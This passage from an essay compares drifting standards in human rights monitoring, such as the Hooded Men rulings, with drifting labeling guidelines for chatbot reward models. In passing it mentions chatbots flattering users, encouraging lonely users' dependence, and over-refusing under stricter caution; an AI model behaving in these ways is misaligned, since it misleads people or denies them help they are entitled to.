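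These figures assume that every output is independent, which is too optimistic when each person labels many of them. If each labeler handles *m* outputs and the changes made by one person have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 outputs per labeler and a guess of ρ = 0.02, 470 becomes about 930, or 19 labelers for each of the experiment's four combinations. All four can use the same outputs.

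Having each labeler read more outputs can't make up for having too few labelers. With eight labelers, as in the PTS experiment, and the same correlation, the results could never be more precise than those from 8 / 0.02 = 400 independent outputs, which is too few to detect a 5-point shift reliably.

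## When is a changed standard an error, and when is it an improvement?

A relabeling experiment can show that labelers have become five points stricter, but not whether they should have. That depends partly on what the labels are for. To find out whether a chatbot flatters its users less than it did last year, researchers need to apply the same standard to both years, and even a flawed standard can usually work if it stays the same. When they are choosing labels to train the next chatbot, they want the best standard available, even if it is new.

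### Measuring change and setting a target

Fariss's correction serves the first purpose, because his concern is comparing years and not the monitors' current judgment. He calls the problem "instrumentation bias," the research-design term for a measuring tool that changes over time. He says better information made the reports more accurate, so the later, harsher reports may well be better. Political scientist Will Moore summarizes the finding similarly in *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, writing that governments limited their worst abuses and monitors moved on to abuses that were less extreme but equally illegal. The monitors of 2010 could have been doing their job well even if a long-run average of their scores was misleading.

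The correction does not favor the old standard either. The model estimates conduct and cut points separately, so a researcher can calculate how any country would probably have scored under any year's standard. In the earlier invented example of flat scores, conduct improved by 1 and both cut points rose by 1, so the chance of the worst score stayed at 27 percent. Applying either year's standard to both years reveals the improvement. The chance of the worst score falls from 27 to 12 percent under the first year's cut points, and from 50 to 27 percent under the second year's.

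### The case for treating drift as error

If researchers remove the drift, they don't have to decide whether the stricter standard was justified. Two researchers who disagree about what counts as police brutality can still agree on a trend. Removing the drift is also fairer to governments, because a stricter standard can leave a government with the same score as before even after it stops killing its opponents.

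The argument fails when abuse shifts to forms the old standard doesn't count. Suppose a standard counts beatings but not hooding or sleep deprivation. A government that switches from beatings to those methods will appear to improve, and the trend will be false because the standard didn't change. A frozen AI judge that misses some kinds of bad behavior has the same weakness.

### A living instrument

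European judges have defended a changing standard for almost fifty years. The European Convention on Human Rights, drafted in 1950, bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without defining either. During the drafting, British delegates objected to a broader text partly because Britain still used corporal punishment. In *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it was degrading for the authorities on the Isle of Man to punish a 15-year-old by birching. The Court called the Convention a "living instrument," to be read in light of present-day conditions.

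Lawson (2020) points out in *A Living Instrument* that this approach was a choice, although the judges presented it as a plain fact about the Convention. The argument for it is that a reading fixed in 1950 would become less relevant as societies changed, and that the preamble refers to the "further realisation" of rights. Kevin Mangan, an Irish member of the commission that then examined cases before they reached the Court, dissented. He thought the states were bound to curb only what they had agreed to curb, and that they had mainly had "really great evils" in mind.

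Lawson answers that only 18 states belonged to the Convention in 1978, and that the 29 that joined later knew they were joining a living instrument. This is a better argument that states consented to the Court's treating the Convention as a living instrument than that the Court had the authority to do so. Sonnleitner (2019) notes that neither the Convention nor the main treaty on interpreting treaties explicitly mentions this method, so the Court developed it on its own.

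The Court accepts some limits. In *Tyrer* it appealed to "commonly accepted standards" among member states, a passage quoted in *European Consensus and the Evolutive Interpretation of the European Convention*. According to Lawson, judges who follow a trend in national laws need to show that the trend exists. If they are responding to a new threat, such as mass surveillance, they need to convince readers that human dignity is at stake. Critics can check a claimed trend against the statute books, but a claim about dignity leaves more room for the judges' own values.

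The recognition of torture that leaves no marks is probably the best example of learning. In *Interpretative evolution of the norm prohibiting torture and inhuman or degrading treatment*, Yildiz (2022) writes that the drafters, with Nazi atrocities in mind, thought mainly of mutilation and other physical injuries. By 1969, in a case against the Greek military government, the commission had adopted a definition that included mental suffering. Yildiz attributes this change to the growth of psychology and a new interest in victims.

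But the idea was older than this account suggests. The European Court of Human Rights' *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (2018) reproduces a 1949 proposal by Seymour Cocks, a British delegate, to ban imprisonment with so much "light, darkness, noise, or silence" that it caused mental suffering. Cocks withdrew it because other delegates thought the general wording already covered the point. So the later judges were partly recovering something the drafters had understood.

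### Concept creep

Psychologist Nick Haslam is less sure that such widening is progress. He calls the gradual broadening of harm-related concepts "concept creep." *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* illustrates it with bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The concept spread horizontally to new kinds of behavior, such as shunning a colleague or abusing someone online. It also spread vertically to milder behavior, including acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

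In a rating model, vertical creep is a moving cut point, while horizontal creep adds a criterion and is harder to correct.

*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two common interpretations of the growing attention to harm. People on the left often see it as moral concern extending to suffering that used to be ignored, while people on the right often see it as over-sensitivity. Evidence that a word now covers more cases can't show which interpretation is right, because both sides expect the word to cover more cases.

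Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, doubts that widening a concept does much damage to communication. Speakers can add detail when they need it, and Spanish speakers don't confuse fingers with toes though they call both *dedos*. Kitsik thinks the real dispute is over attention. A term such as "sexual harassment" provokes emotion and invokes commitments institutions have already made, so whatever people include under it tends to get more money and time. Haslam likewise worries that a broad concept of mental disorder could draw resources away from severe illness.

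Kitsik's point about language is convincing for conversation but not for scores. A CIRI torture score of 0 comes with no qualifying words, so Sweden in 2011 could get the same score as Guatemala in 1983. A yes-or-no "harmful" label also hides differences in severity. Developers who widen a category could reduce this loss by recording severity separately.

### Telling learning from widening and pressure

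No single test can separate these explanations, but several kinds of evidence would help:

| Evidence | Points toward learning | Points toward undue widening or pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the change | New facts about harm, or a more consistent use of an accepted principle | No reason beyond a shortage of worse cases |
| Judgments made at the time | Some people with the same facts already reached the newer verdict | Hardly anyone did |
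| Application | The same for allies and rivals | Depends on who is being judged |
| Response to frequency | The standard holds when bad cases become common again | The standard loosens again |

The last row comes from Levari's experiments, in which students' concept of blue changed with how often blue dots appeared, although the students had learned nothing about blue.

### The Hooded Men

A case from Northern Ireland is a good test because opinions changed about how to label the same conduct. In 1971, British security forces subjected 14 men held without trial to the "five techniques": forced standing against a wall, hooding, loud noise, and deprivation of sleep and of food and drink. An official inquiry found that two of the men had spent 23 and 29 hours at the wall.

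In 1976 the European Commission of Human Rights classified the five interrogation techniques Britain had used on detainees in Northern Ireland as torture. Two years later the European Court of Human Rights classified them as inhuman and degrading treatment instead, because the suffering lacked the "intensity and cruelty" necessary for torture. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the UK Supreme Court said in 2021 that the treatment would probably count as torture "applying the standards of 2021."

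New facts explain little of the disagreement. Psychiatrists in the 1970s disagreed about whether the treatment caused lasting damage. Two expected long-term symptoms like those of victims of Nazi persecution, while two others thought the acute symptoms had been minor. The commission called the treatment torture despite this uncertainty, and the European Court of Human Rights later noted that it had not mentioned long-term effects in its 1978 legal reasoning.

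The judgments made at the time are stronger evidence. The commission reached the stricter verdict on the same facts the Court relied on, and the British government did not contest that verdict before the Court. Calling the techniques torture therefore didn't require the standards of 2021.

There are also signs of political pressure behind the milder label. In a 1977 memo to the prime minister, Merlyn Rees, a former Northern Ireland secretary, wrote that he should have referred to "interrogation in depth" instead of "methods of torture." According to UK Human Rights Blog's *One date to rule them all* (2022), the Supreme Court found that Rees preferred to avoid the word "torture" because it contradicted the government's public position. Yildiz's book *Between Forbearance and Audacity* argues more generally that the early Court kept the ban narrow to appease member states. This evidence makes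 the 1978 judges' standard doubtful as a neutral baseline, though it doesn't prove that they gave in to Britain.

Politics also influenced the newer standard. The Court did apply it to an established democracy, France, in *Selmouni*, but Yildiz links the Court's later boldness to its greater independence and its wish to teach new members in Eastern Europe.

On balance, the evidence favors learning, in the sense of correcting a mistake that some people had recognized at the time. Creep is a poor explanation, because making someone stand hooded against a wall for a day is not a mild case. The same criteria would be much harder to apply to the drift in the State Department's reports, which consists of thousands of small word choices that the writers seldom explained.

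The courts still haven't replaced the old label. In 2018 the European Court refused, by six votes to one, to revise the 1978 judgment. It assessed the request under the case law of the 1970s, for the sake of legal certainty. Amnesty International stressed that the ruling did not mean the techniques fell short of torture under today's law. Legal scholar Alan Greene (2018) thought the Court had missed a chance to correct a historic wrong whose effects had spread around the world. Both are right, and their disagreement shows why a record that uses an old standard should also include the verdict under the current one.

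### Old mistakes and accidental mixtures

AI developers face a version of this problem whenever they revise a guideline. Converting new labels to an old standard is reasonable for measuring a trend, but training on the converted labels would bring back whatever the revision was meant to fix. For example, training on labels converted to the standard OpenAI used before its October 2025 revision would again reward answers that encourage lonely users to depend on a chatbot.

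Pooling old and new labels can also make a reward model's preferences depend on how many labels the developer happened to collect in each period. Suppose labelers preferred answer A to answer B 70 percent of the time under the old guideline, but only 20 percent under the new one. If the developer has three old labels for every new one, A wins 57.5 percent of the pooled comparisons, and the model learns to favor the answer that labelers usually reject under the current guideline. With equal numbers of old and new labels, A wins only 45 percent, and the model learns to favor B.

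Giving old labels less weight shifts the mixture of standards toward the current one, but the discount rate still determines the mixture. A developer could instead relabel the comparisons a revision affects and keep the rest. Or it could attach the guideline version to every label, train the reward model to learn each standard separately, and then choose which version to train the chatbot on.

### Reporting two series

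For evaluation, a developer can publish one series at a fixed standard and another at the current one. In the earlier example with 400 frozen items, labelers flagged 20 percent of outputs in both years. If the frozen items were a random sample of the first year's outputs, the figures would be:

| | Year 1 outputs | Year 2 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels as collected | 20% | 20% |
| Year 1 standard for both | 20% | 12.7% |
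| Year 2 standard for both | 30% | 20% |

The fixed and current series both show that the chatbot improved. The current series also shows that a fifth of its outputs still fall short of what the developer now expects.

The two series can also move in opposite directions. Suppose insulting answers fall from 10 to 5 percent of outputs while answers that encourage dependence rise from 5 to 15 percent, and no answer does both. Under a standard that counts only insults, the failure rate halves. Under one that counts both, it rises from 15 to 20 percent. Readers need both series to see the progress on insults as well as the new problem.

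Publishing two series would also improve developers' incentives. A developer that publishes only its latest labels looks worse when it tightens its standard and better when it loosens it, even if the model hasn't changed. With both series, readers can see how much of a change in results came from the standard.

Human rights researchers can only partly correct for a changed standard by rescoring old reports, because rescoring can't recover abuses that the reports left out. AI developers can relabel the original outputs if they have stored them. Eventually a fixed standard won't adequately cover new kinds of output, and developers will need a new baseline. They should then label one batch of outputs under both standards to link the old series of labels to the new one.

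### Who should change the standard

If Kitsik is right that these disputes are about what deserves attention, labelers shouldn't settle them by letting their standards drift. Labelers are often the first to notice that a guideline gives bad results, so they need a way to report it. But somebody accountable should make the change, date it and give reasons. The State Department's 2025 instructions showed that a written order isn't enough. The stated reasons also have to account for the changes that follow.

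A developer has a weaker claim than the European Court to decide alone whether a changed standard is an improvement. The Court interprets a treaty that states chose to join, whereas a developer writes its own guideline, applies it and profits from the results. Lawson's two demands would be a sensible minimum for developers: evidence that the people affected share the new norm, or that the old one missed a harm.

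Lawson observes that the wording of the European *Selmouni* judgment seems to allow standards only to rise. That may suit a ban on torture, but it transfers badly to chatbots, because a chatbot that applies a stricter standard of caution will also refuse more people who needed an answer. Developers sometimes loosen a rule, as OpenAI did with refusals in 2025. Loosening should require the same evidence as tightening. An outside evaluator could keep the frozen outputs and old guidelines so that whoever changes the standard can't also rewrite the earlier results.
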